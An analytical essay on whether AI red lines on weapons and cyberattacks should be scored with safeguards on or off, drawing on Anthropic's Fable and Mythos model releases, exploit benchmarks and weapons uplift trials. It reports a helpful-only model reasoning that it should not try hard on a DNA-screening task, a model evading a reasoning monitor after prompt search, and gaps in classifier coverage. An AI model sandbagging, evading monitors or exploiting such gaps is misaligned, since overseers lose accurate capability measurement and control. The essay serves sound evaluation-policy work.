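# Should AI red lines on weapons and cyberattacks be scored with safeguards on or off?

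## The red lines and the two versions of a model

In the debate over artificial intelligence, a red line is a limit that no AI system should cross, regardless of who built it or how useful it is. In Beijing in March 2024, an international group of scientists proposed two of the red lines under discussion, one on weapons of mass destruction and one on damaging cyberattacks. Anyone applying them has to decide which version of a system to test, and a release from the summer of 2026 shows why that is awkward.

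On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a single large language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, states that the two have the same weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They differ in their safeguards. If a member of the public asks Fable 5 for help breaking into a network, an automated check should stop the request, but a partner who asks Mythos 5 for the same help meets no such check. Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons if it had no safeguards, and that it was fit to sell to everybody with them. The company kept this arrangement in September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share "identical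 model weights" according to their own *System Card* (2026).

One way to judge whether a model has crossed a red line is to score the unmitigated model, the one without safeguards, because safeguards can fail. Another is to score the safeguarded system, meaning the model together with everything between it and its users, because that is what people can use. Some researchers want both scores on record.

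### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West, which began near Oxford in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Beijing Academy of AI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the resulting statement. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, as well as UK government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Some signatories would themselves be subject to the red lines, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the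 head of research at ByteDance. On the second day, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. It remains a non-binding recommendation.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five red lines. Three concern systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or deceive their designers and regulators. The weapons line rules out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, and also covers violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The cyberattack line rules out any AI system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that lead to "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

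The signatories also wanted tests for the red lines in place before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing them. They asked for investment in red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and in automated evaluation under human oversight. Developers should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", for example through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A developer who cannot do this fails to meet the standard, even if no regulator has shown that the system is dangerous. But the statement does not specify which version of the system the demonstration must cover.

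### What the wording covers

The cyberattack line is about ability, since it uses the words "able to", whereas the line on power seeking is about conduct and says that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A model that could empty a bank's accounts but has never tried is therefore over the cyberattack line. On the face of it, so is a model that could do it if somebody switched off a filter. The word "autonomously" also supports scoring with safeguards off, because it excludes the human user, and much of what a company does to protect its product involves controlling users.

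The passage on governance also supports this reading. The signatories wanted rules to ensure that "developed or deployed systems" do not breach the lines. A system that a company has developed but not deployed has no customers and may not yet have filters or account checks, so it could breach a line only through what the model can do. The signatories also asked governments to register large training runs, which have no product attached.

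However, the wording of both red lines favours scoring with safeguards on, because they refer to an "AI system". The signatories used "model" elsewhere, for registration and for the "dangerous models" whose distribution governments should be able to stem. Read strictly, a system includes its filters, and a system that blocks every attack at the first step is not able to execute one. It is doubtful how much weight this distinction can bear, because the statement is short, came out of a day's discussion, and seems to use the two terms rather freely.

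The weapons line leans towards scoring the product with its safeguards on, though less than it first appears to. The line concerns increases in people's ability, and a product that refuses every dangerous question leaves its users about where they were. The natural test would be to give people the product and measure what they gain. But the signatories wrote "actors", not "users", and actors include an intelligence service that steals the weights, an employee with internal access, and a customer who has found a way past the filters. The safeguards that ordinary customers meet do little to limit what these actors can design.

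Under the red line on deception, no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators about its "likelihood or capability to cross any of the preceding red lines". This wording seems to imply that a model can be capable of crossing a line without having crossed it. A capable model behind good safeguards would then not have crossed any line yet. But the phrase also puts capability beside likelihood as something regulators need to know, which is close to a request for both scores, with safeguards on and off.

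Later paraphrases of the Beijing statement do not settle which version of a model to score. The organisers summed up the proposal as a ban on developing certain systems, including those that "enable building weapons of mass destruction and conducting cyberattacks", and a ban on development points to the model itself. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cited the statement as a similar idea, gave "breaking into computer systems" as an example of what a red line forbids, which is conduct. Yao's university, Tsinghua, reported in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) that participants at the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, listed hardening the safeguards on frontier models among their priorities, along with better evaluation. That priority does not establish whether a well-guarded model complies with the red line, so anyone who turns the Beijing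 wording into an agreement will have to specify this.

### Where the safeguards sit

Developers use several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by Bengio, calls this defence-in-depth. Anthropic's two models show how these layers work in a commercial service.

A user's account determines which version of the model they can use. The public gets Fable 5. Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software, get Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones still on. "Safeguards off" can therefore describe several different settings, and a score means little unless it is reported with the safeguards that were off.

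The request then reaches the model, which has been through refusal training. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings, partly to reward it for declining dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse ends up in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) distinguishes this tendency from refusals that come from a separate program, which a developer can add when it serves the model over the internet.

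Such a program is a classifier, an automated check that looks for dangerous material and blocks it. Anthropic screens for cyberattacks in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it processes each conversation. Conversations that the probe flags go to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the conversation. Anthropic trained the second model on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It weighted the training material towards long, multi-step tasks because it regards those as the route to widespread abuse.

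In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request passes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and the user gets a notice, a process called fallback. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason attached, unless they have set up fallback themselves. Anthropic's early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Monitoring comes last and covers many requests at once. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to find new jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards) and attacks spread over many conversations. It also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks.

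Refusal training is the only one of these layers contained in the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights does not get the classifiers, the fallback, the logs or the account checks, which stay on the developer's servers. Bowen and colleagues note that further training can remove the refusal habit from a model whose weights anyone can download. The score of a safeguarded system therefore applies to people who use the model through the developer's service, and is weak evidence of what anyone else could do with it.

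Even the companies use these terms loosely. In its September card, Anthropic says in one place that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" and in another that it has "no safeguards". The second phrase cannot mean that the model lacks refusal training, because the same card reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. To test the model without refusal training, testers need another version.

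### Helpful-only models

When a model refuses to plan the synthesis of a virus, testers can't tell whether it could have done so. Developers get around this by testing a helpful-only model, a version that refuses almost nothing. For example, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could conduct an influence campaign by itself. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short. The fully trained version refused, so the testers learned about its safeguards but not its ability.

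A developer could save a copy of the model before refusal training begins, but Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train for usefulness and refusal at the same time. They then have to make a version that doesn't refuse. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used further training to remove the harmless behaviour.

A helpful-only model is a stand-in for the released model, and the two can differ. Anthropic ran its expert red teaming and several of its weapons tests on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5. It never compared that version directly with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

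Some reluctance may also remain in the helpful-only version. Anthropic had a different model grade 2,440 test transcripts for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance, including 1,700 of the helpful-only version working on biology tasks. Nine transcripts scored high enough for a researcher to read. In six of them, the helpful-only model considered refusing and then went ahead. In two, where the task was to design DNA fragments that would evade the screening of DNA orders, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have a significant effect on its conclusions, and nine cases is very few. But the count depends on what the grading model detected, and reluctance that doesn't appear in the written reasoning would be harder to catch. Other developers have had more obvious problems. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta, in a cybersecurity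 study, had tested models "without guardrails" that still refused.

Even a fully willing model may do less than it could, because results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and supporting software that testers use to draw out a performance. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded until an automated search for a better prompt raised its success rate to 9.2%, with no change to the weights. This is why Bowen and colleagues say that tests of the unmitigated model can only approximate the worst case. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers have not found the right prompt.

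### From a test result to a halt

The weapons line depends on uplift, the researchers' term for how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Testers measure it by comparing people who work with the model and people who work without it. In one Anthropic trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked on a novel chemical agent with the model's help and three worked with the internet alone, and outside experts graded the results. A trial of ten people can detect only a large difference. The Beijing signatories attached no number to "substantially".

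Companies have tried to be more definite by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that call for a stated response. A model reaches the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached it, and responds with classifiers, access controls and security against theft of the weights. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins, summarising the 2026 edition of the international safety report, describes such rules as "if-then" commitments. A developer who makes one expects its models to pass the threshold and plans to carry on when they do, whereas a red line does not provide for carrying on.

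The Beijing signatories largely left future institutions to decide what should happen when a system crosses a red line. Later in 2024, participants in the dialogues met in Venice and called for agreement on red lines and on how to respond to a breach, Futurism reported. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on operational red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. The most drastic response would be a halt trigger, a finding that obliges developers to stop training or releasing more capable models.

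If red lines are scored on the unmitigated model, a halt trigger could fire over weights that sit on a guarded server and have harmed nobody. Developers would have to stop because of what a special test version did in a laboratory, even if the product on sale passes dangerous requests to a weaker model. If red lines are scored on the safeguarded system, the trigger would not fire as long as the safeguards held, however capable the underlying model became. A developer could clear an adverse finding by adding a filter without changing the model. The trigger would fire only after somebody had shown a way past the safeguards, when the weights already existed, perhaps in more than one place. It also could not stop a training run based on that run's own results, because there would not yet be a product to score.

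## What tests find with safeguards off and on

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards, so testing both could show how the two ways of scoring a red line compare. However, Anthropic chose which version to run for each test, and it ran nearly all its tests of dangerous ability on Mythos 5 or a related helpful-only model. For the cyber tests, it explained that the underlying model's ability matters most to its risk assessment. It used Fable 5 mainly to test whether the safeguards work. As a result, outsiders know much more about what the underlying model can do than about what customers can get it to do.

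### Cyberattack tests with safeguards off

Anthropic developed its Firefox 147 test with Mozilla, the browser's maker, to measure whether a model can write an exploit, a program that turns a software flaw into control over the software. The model gets 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the browser. It has to work out which are useful, pick one and build an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which code on a web page should never be able to do. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 had five attempts at each category and produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable model on general release, managed 8.8%. It often gained control of a processor register, which earns half credit, but rarely went on to produce a working attack.

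Anthropic got the 88.4% figure by testing Mythos 5 on Firefox's JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The flaws had also already been fixed in Firefox 148, so the figure is not the rate at which Mythos 5 could take over someone's browser.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark, leaves more of the defences on. It covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and divides an attack into 16 automatically checked steps, called flags, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 flags when the test software prompted it to keep going after an early stop, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 4.44 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Without the prompting, it averaged 10.44 and reached the last step on more than half of the flaws. The model receives the patch that fixes each flaw, which shows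 it where to look, so the test resembles an attack on people who haven't installed an update more than a search for unknown flaws.

Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, named after the Google project it draws on, gives a model an entry point into fully patched open-source software. The model has to find a flaw, with no hint about where one might be, and start building an exploit. Mythos 5 crashed 80.0% of roughly 830 targets and earned the top grade, for hijacking the program's execution, on 13 of them.

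In September Anthropic repeated all three tests on Mythos 5.1, again with safeguards off. It also published some figures for Claude Opus 5, a general-release model that had come out in the meantime.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% | 52.4% | 98.0% |
| ExploitBench: average flags out of 16, with prompting | 5.56 | 10.75 | – | 12.61 |
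| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top grade | 0 | 13 | 4 | 17 |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets crashed | 61.5% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

The three newer models are about equally good at finding flaws but differ in how often they can turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. If that is right, a developer who was only trying to build a better general-purpose model could cross a red line scored with safeguards off.

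Carrying out an attack takes much more than writing one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran early versions of Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, where an attack requires many linked steps across different machines. On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", the model completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It failed on "Doing Life", a similar network with antivirus software and some other basic protections, though it often got to step 21 of 23, the furthest any model had reached. It also failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had successfully attacked in 3 of 10 attempts.

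The institute concluded that Mythos 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is already inside. It cautioned that nobody defends the test networks and that alarms are logged but ignored. The model is also given a starting position and a goal, so it doesn't have to choose a victim or break in. These conditions make the model look more capable, but the cap on how much text it could process probably held it back.

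Anthropic sorts such results into two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known methods, but still needs human input to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself, develops new offensive techniques and adapts to keep its foothold. Anthropic placed both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1. It noted that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2, but that the company had not yet seen any novel offensive capability.

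The Beijing cyberattack line is easier to cross than Tier 2 because it requires autonomy and serious damage, but not novelty. A model that combined well-known techniques to empty a company's accounts without human help would cross the Beijing line but not reach Tier 2. The six completed runs on "The Last Ones" look like a small version of this. Nobody has tested whether the same attack would work against a real company or cost it enough to count as "serious financial losses". The tests therefore place Mythos 5 near the line, but the Beijing statement is too vague to determine which side it is on.

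### Cyberattack tests with safeguards on

Anthropic also ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's cyber safeguards on. It tested each of the 41 flaws five times with the extra prompting and five times without, for a total of 410 episodes. The safeguards flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic found that the classifiers also fired consistently across its other cyber tests. Since most interfaces send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, the company concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and offers no uplift over it. It therefore published no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5. By this reasoning, the same weights score 88.4% on the Firefox test with safeguards off and about 8.8% with them on.

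The lower figure is an inference with some weak points. For the 27 turns before the flag, the user is working with the full model, and Anthropic does not report how many steps of the attack that model had completed by then. Perhaps it had mostly been reading code. But if it had already located the flaw and sketched a plan, Opus 4.8 might do better continuing that conversation than starting from scratch. The inference also assumes that the user makes no serious effort to get around the filters, but an attacker would.

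The score also depends on which model handles the blocked requests. At launch, Fable 5 sent them to the most recent Opus model. By September that was Opus 5, which can write a full Firefox exploit in about half of its trials, but Anthropic had Fable 5.1 fall back to the older Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had used Opus 5 instead, the safeguarded system's implied Firefox score could have risen about sixfold without any change to Fable's weights, unless Opus 5's own filters blocked the requests.

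Fable 5.1's filters let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers, since defenders usually have the source. This is a reasonable concession to people trying to fix their own software, but it also gives the full model to anyone who only wants to find flaws in open-source code. The full model crashes considerably more OSS-Fuzz targets than Opus 4.8. The claim that Fable 5.1 adds nothing to Opus 4.8 holds for the tests Anthropic ran, which all require an exploit as well as a flaw, but it probably doesn't hold for finding flaws alone.

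Harmless tasks give a cleaner comparison, because developers will publish both scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) pointed out a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap, in a footnote, to cyber safeguards that were triggered by tasks that involved no cyberattack. According to paddo, users had complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking firm found that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

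On ordinary harmful requests, the extra safeguards make no measurable difference. Anthropic tested both versions on prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 gave a harmless response 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5 did so 97.09% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. These harmless responses come from refusal training, which both versions share. Turning the extra safeguards on or off therefore changes the system's behavior greatly in only a few areas, including the two that the Beijing lines cover, and makes little difference elsewhere.

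### Tests of help with weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and the company treats Mythos 5 as having reached it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team without such a specialist to complete every step from designing an agent to dispersing it.

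None of the tests for either threshold used Fable 5. Anthropic used the helpful-only version for the expert red teaming, the uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests. It used the finished Mythos 5 for the automated CB-2 tests and a tabletop exercise, whose tasks don't provoke refusals.

Two of the CB-1 tests are long virology tasks in which the model designs the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Anthropic developed them with outside specialists, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one and 0.77 on the other, where two earlier models had scored slightly higher. Anthropic traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped sub-steps credited in the marking scheme, and did not think the model was less capable. On a separate set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, while human experts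 averaged 0.221. In another test, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5 produced designs that counted as workable under the test's marking scheme for 2 of 10 viruses.

These scores are less exact than they look. In September Anthropic updated the software that runs the image questions, and the order of two models reversed. Opus 5 had led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, but on the new version Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. The company also plans to retire the DNA test because it doubts that a pass is a good indication of whether the design would function biologically. Mythos 5.1 cleared the 0.80 mark on both long virology tasks, by 0.01 on one and 0.07 on the other.

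Uplift trials come closer to testing what the Beijing weapons line covers. In the trial with ten chemists, those with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, and graders rated the uplift moderate. The attack plans looked plausible, but they relied on physics that nobody had checked, and the model couldn't solve the problems of producing larger quantities.

For the biological trial, Anthropic assembled five teams of three, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, and the least uplift in acquiring and producing an agent. Reviewers stress-tested the plans and found critical gaps in every one. All five teams had the model, so there was no group without it to compare them with. The uplift is therefore the participants' own estimate, and people may not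 be good judges of how they would have done without a tool they have just spent hours using.

Experts who worked on the problem with the model also disagreed about how much it helped. In September they rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook, to 4, for insights that few people in the world could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

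The automated CB-2 tests use unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. In one test, from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts how other sequences will perform and designs better ones. Dyno gave the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. Anthropic says this skill is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological agents.

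### The tabletop exercise

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a trial with six biologists who had doctorates. Anthropic paired each of them with an expert in using language models and gave the pairs 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, a rice fungus engineered to resist RNA-based treatments. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on this fungus or on resistance to it. The other three were general microbiologists. Independent graders ranked two of the generalist teams above all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. They estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, or 72.5 on average.

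CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists, and here generalists with the model did as well as the specialists or better, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five, and with a little more luck they could do so even if the specialists kept a real advantage. Every team had Mythos 5, so the exercise also can't show how large the gap between generalists and specialists would have been without it.

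Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and this time the specialists did slightly better. But the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was noticing small technical problems. For example, they saw that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways and would interfere with each other, which the model had not flagged. The two exercises suggest that the model closes most of the gap between generalists and specialists on a task like this. The more dramatic June result was probably partly luck.

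The exercise for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November, used two new scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards, and the exercise used Mythos. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A team of experts on these viruses wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 days for the work done with Opus 5.5, another Claude model. The 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 from June because the tasks were different.

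### Why Anthropic stopped short of CB-2

In June, Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2. First, the model reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely produced anything the reviewers considered new. Second, its strategic judgement was poor. It tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out requests even after detecting flaws in them. Chemists noticed that it presented a figure with the same confidence whether it had looked the figure up, interpolated it or invented it, and they could only tell which by redoing the work. Someone who needs the model in place of a specialist might miss these mistakes, which a specialist would catch.

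Anthropic also could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory before the launch, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Reviewers may overrate a plan that would fail in the lab or underrate one that would succeed. The company added that AI systems often do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of Mythos 5 took both scientific expertise and skill with language models.

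Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its experts saw in Mythos 5.1, such as overconfident plans, are more pronounced in the helpful-only version they used than in the released model. It thought the results were still relevant, but said this modestly reduced its confidence. If so, a test designed to measure the worst case has understated it. The September card is also inconsistent about which version was tested. Its summary of the risk findings says that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, while the detailed account says that several weapons tests used an earlier, helpful-only one. Anyone enforcing a red line would have to resolve such discrepancies before looking at the scores.

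### Crossed, not ruled out, or judged not crossed

Companies' statements about thresholds can sound alike even when the evidence behind them is very different. Sometimes tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, as with Mythos 5 and cyber Tier 1. A program that captures the secret file has plainly worked, and Tier 1 requires little more than useful technical help.

Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 crosses the CB-1 threshold, and treats the model as though it does. AI companies have been making findings like this since 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic training make such weapons. In July, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice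 cause severe harm. By 2026 such findings were routine, and some of the wording had become less cautious. In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the results section it writes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

Anthropic judged from mixed evidence that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. It called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and placed the model near the threshold. It was more definite that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed, despite modest gains in capability, because the main weaknesses remained. Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way, as CB-1 but not CB-2.

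Whether a model sets off a halt trigger depends as much on what must be proved as on whether its safeguards are on or off. Mythos 5 would not have set off a trigger that required proof that a model had crossed a weapons threshold, even with every safeguard removed. The Beijing signatories instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a model had not crossed the line. If the line were CB-1, Mythos 5 would have failed that standard, and so would Claude Opus 4 a year earlier.

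Companies also have limited reason to find out for certain whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it may go into less detail on this question when the right protections are already in place, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment of risk. That is sensible for a company deciding how to release a product, but less helpful to a regulator that has to decide whether a line has been crossed. The better a developer's safeguards are, the less it may investigate what the model can do without them.

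### How the thresholds compare with the Beijing weapons line

Anthropic puts Mythos 5 below CB-2, but also thinks that without safeguards the model can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both can be true because CB-2 tests whether a model can replace experts. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 would probably make a team of expert weapon builders faster and more likely to succeed without replacing any of its members.

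The Beijing weapons line makes no such distinction. It covers any system that substantially increases the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction, and a team of experts is an actor. Unlike CB-2, it does not require the model to help with production or dispersal. There seems to be little difference between "significantly" and "substantially". On a plain reading of Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5 without safeguards crosses the Beijing line, or at least the company cannot show that it doesn't.

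One reason to hesitate is that the assessment comes from paper exercises and expert opinion. Another is that the gains experts reported were mostly in speed and breadth, which may not be what the signatories had in mind. CB-1 also fits the Beijing wording less well than CB-2, because a known weapon already has a design. Help with making one is arguably not help with designing it, though it could still fall under the part of the red line about violating the weapons conventions.

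Anthropic's thresholds can also change. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He thought it reasonable to put this scenario first, but worried about considering nothing else. A model that made many existing expert teams more productive might increase the danger a good deal without meeting the definition. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it. Anthropic has set marks for individual tests, such as the 0.80 for virology, but no overall score at which CB-2 takes effect.

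With safeguards on, there is even less evidence about weapons. Anthropic judges that Fable 5's biology classifiers and other protections significantly reduce the risk from novel weapons. It rates the remaining risk as low, but higher than for any previous model and very uncertain, partly because a determined state might steal the weights. This rating is a judgement about the safeguards and the likely attackers. To measure uplift with safeguards on, Anthropic would have to repeat its trials with people using Fable 5, and neither the June nor the September card reports such a trial.

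The result would also soon be out of date. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, two months after the launch, because they were stopping too much legitimate work. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. If Anthropic had measured the uplift from Fable 5 in June, it would have had to measure it again in August, even though the product's name had not changed.

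## The case for scoring the model without safeguards

People who want to score red lines without safeguards hold that a model crosses a line about ability as soon as it has the ability, whatever safeguards its developer adds. A filter makes an attack less likely but doesn't change what the model can do. A score without safeguards also would not have gone out of date in August, when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters without replacing the model.

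Bowen and colleagues make several of the arguments for this view but don't fully hold it, since they also want developers to publish results with safeguards on. The US government once wrote the idea into a legal definition, and Anthropic words its capability thresholds similarly.

### The 2023 executive order

The Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined "dual-use foundation models" as models with at least tens of billions of parameters, a wide range of uses, and strong performance on tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Two of its examples of such tasks resemble the Beijing red lines, which came five months later. One was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. The other was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets.

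Under the official text, models meet the definition "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to stop them from using the dangerous abilities. The definition also includes any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" those abilities, so refusal training that a user could easily remove would not have exempted a model. The order defined an "AI model" as a component of an information system and an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that uses AI. Its dual-use category applied to models, whereas the Beijing signatories wrote their red lines about systems.

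This is a precedent for classifying models, but not for halting them. The order used the category to direct work such as new guidelines for red teaming, and companies could still train and sell models in that category. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, repeated the definition, including the sentence on safeguards, in its report on open-weight models.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed another, Executive Order 14409, which again sorts models by what they can do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it calls for classified tests of cyber ability to identify "covered frontier models". The new order left federal agencies to define that term, so it did not settle whether the tests should run with safeguards on.

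### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines both of its weapons thresholds as abilities. The lower threshold (CB-1) uses the phrase "with the ability to significantly help", the higher threshold (CB-2) uses "can functionally substitute", and neither definition mentions safeguards.

For the higher threshold, a footnote also suggests comparing against what a weapons team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed baseline like this, comparisons can miss steady progress, because a series of products could each add little to the one before and together add a great deal. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 gave no cyber uplift, for example, was relative to Opus 4.8, its own earlier model.

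In June, Anthropic called the cyber results it got without safeguards "most relevant to our risk assessment" and added that they also reflect what its vetted partners can use.

But under Anthropic's policy, a developer can continue after its model crosses a threshold if it has a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the weights. At the higher threshold, this argument must hold even for well-funded teams, and Anthropic thinks that would probably require security near level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following it alone. The company therefore assesses the model without safeguards to decide whether a threshold applies, and assesses the safeguards to decide whether to continue. Supporters of a halt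 trigger would score models the same way but require development to stop when a model crosses a threshold.

### Untried attacks

Testers can try only some of the possible attacks on a safeguarded system, so Bowen and colleagues say that such tests give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary might cause. If a red line is meant to rule out the worst that any attacker could do, these tests cannot show that a model complies.

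The reasoning is simple to write down. Let A be the set of all possible attacks, T the attacks that testers have tried, and h(a) the harm that attack a makes possible. Since T is part of A:

max h(a) over T ≤ max h(a) over A

More testing can narrow the gap, but people keep inventing attacks after the tests end. Even if 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose at random, but look for weak points and share what works.

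Scoring the model without safeguards estimates the most it can do. Bypassing a filter doesn't make the model more capable, so no jailbreak can get it to do a task that it can't do without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues think that a model that refuses reliably and has no dangerous abilities is probably safe even for open-weight release, because it stays safe when somebody removes the refusals.

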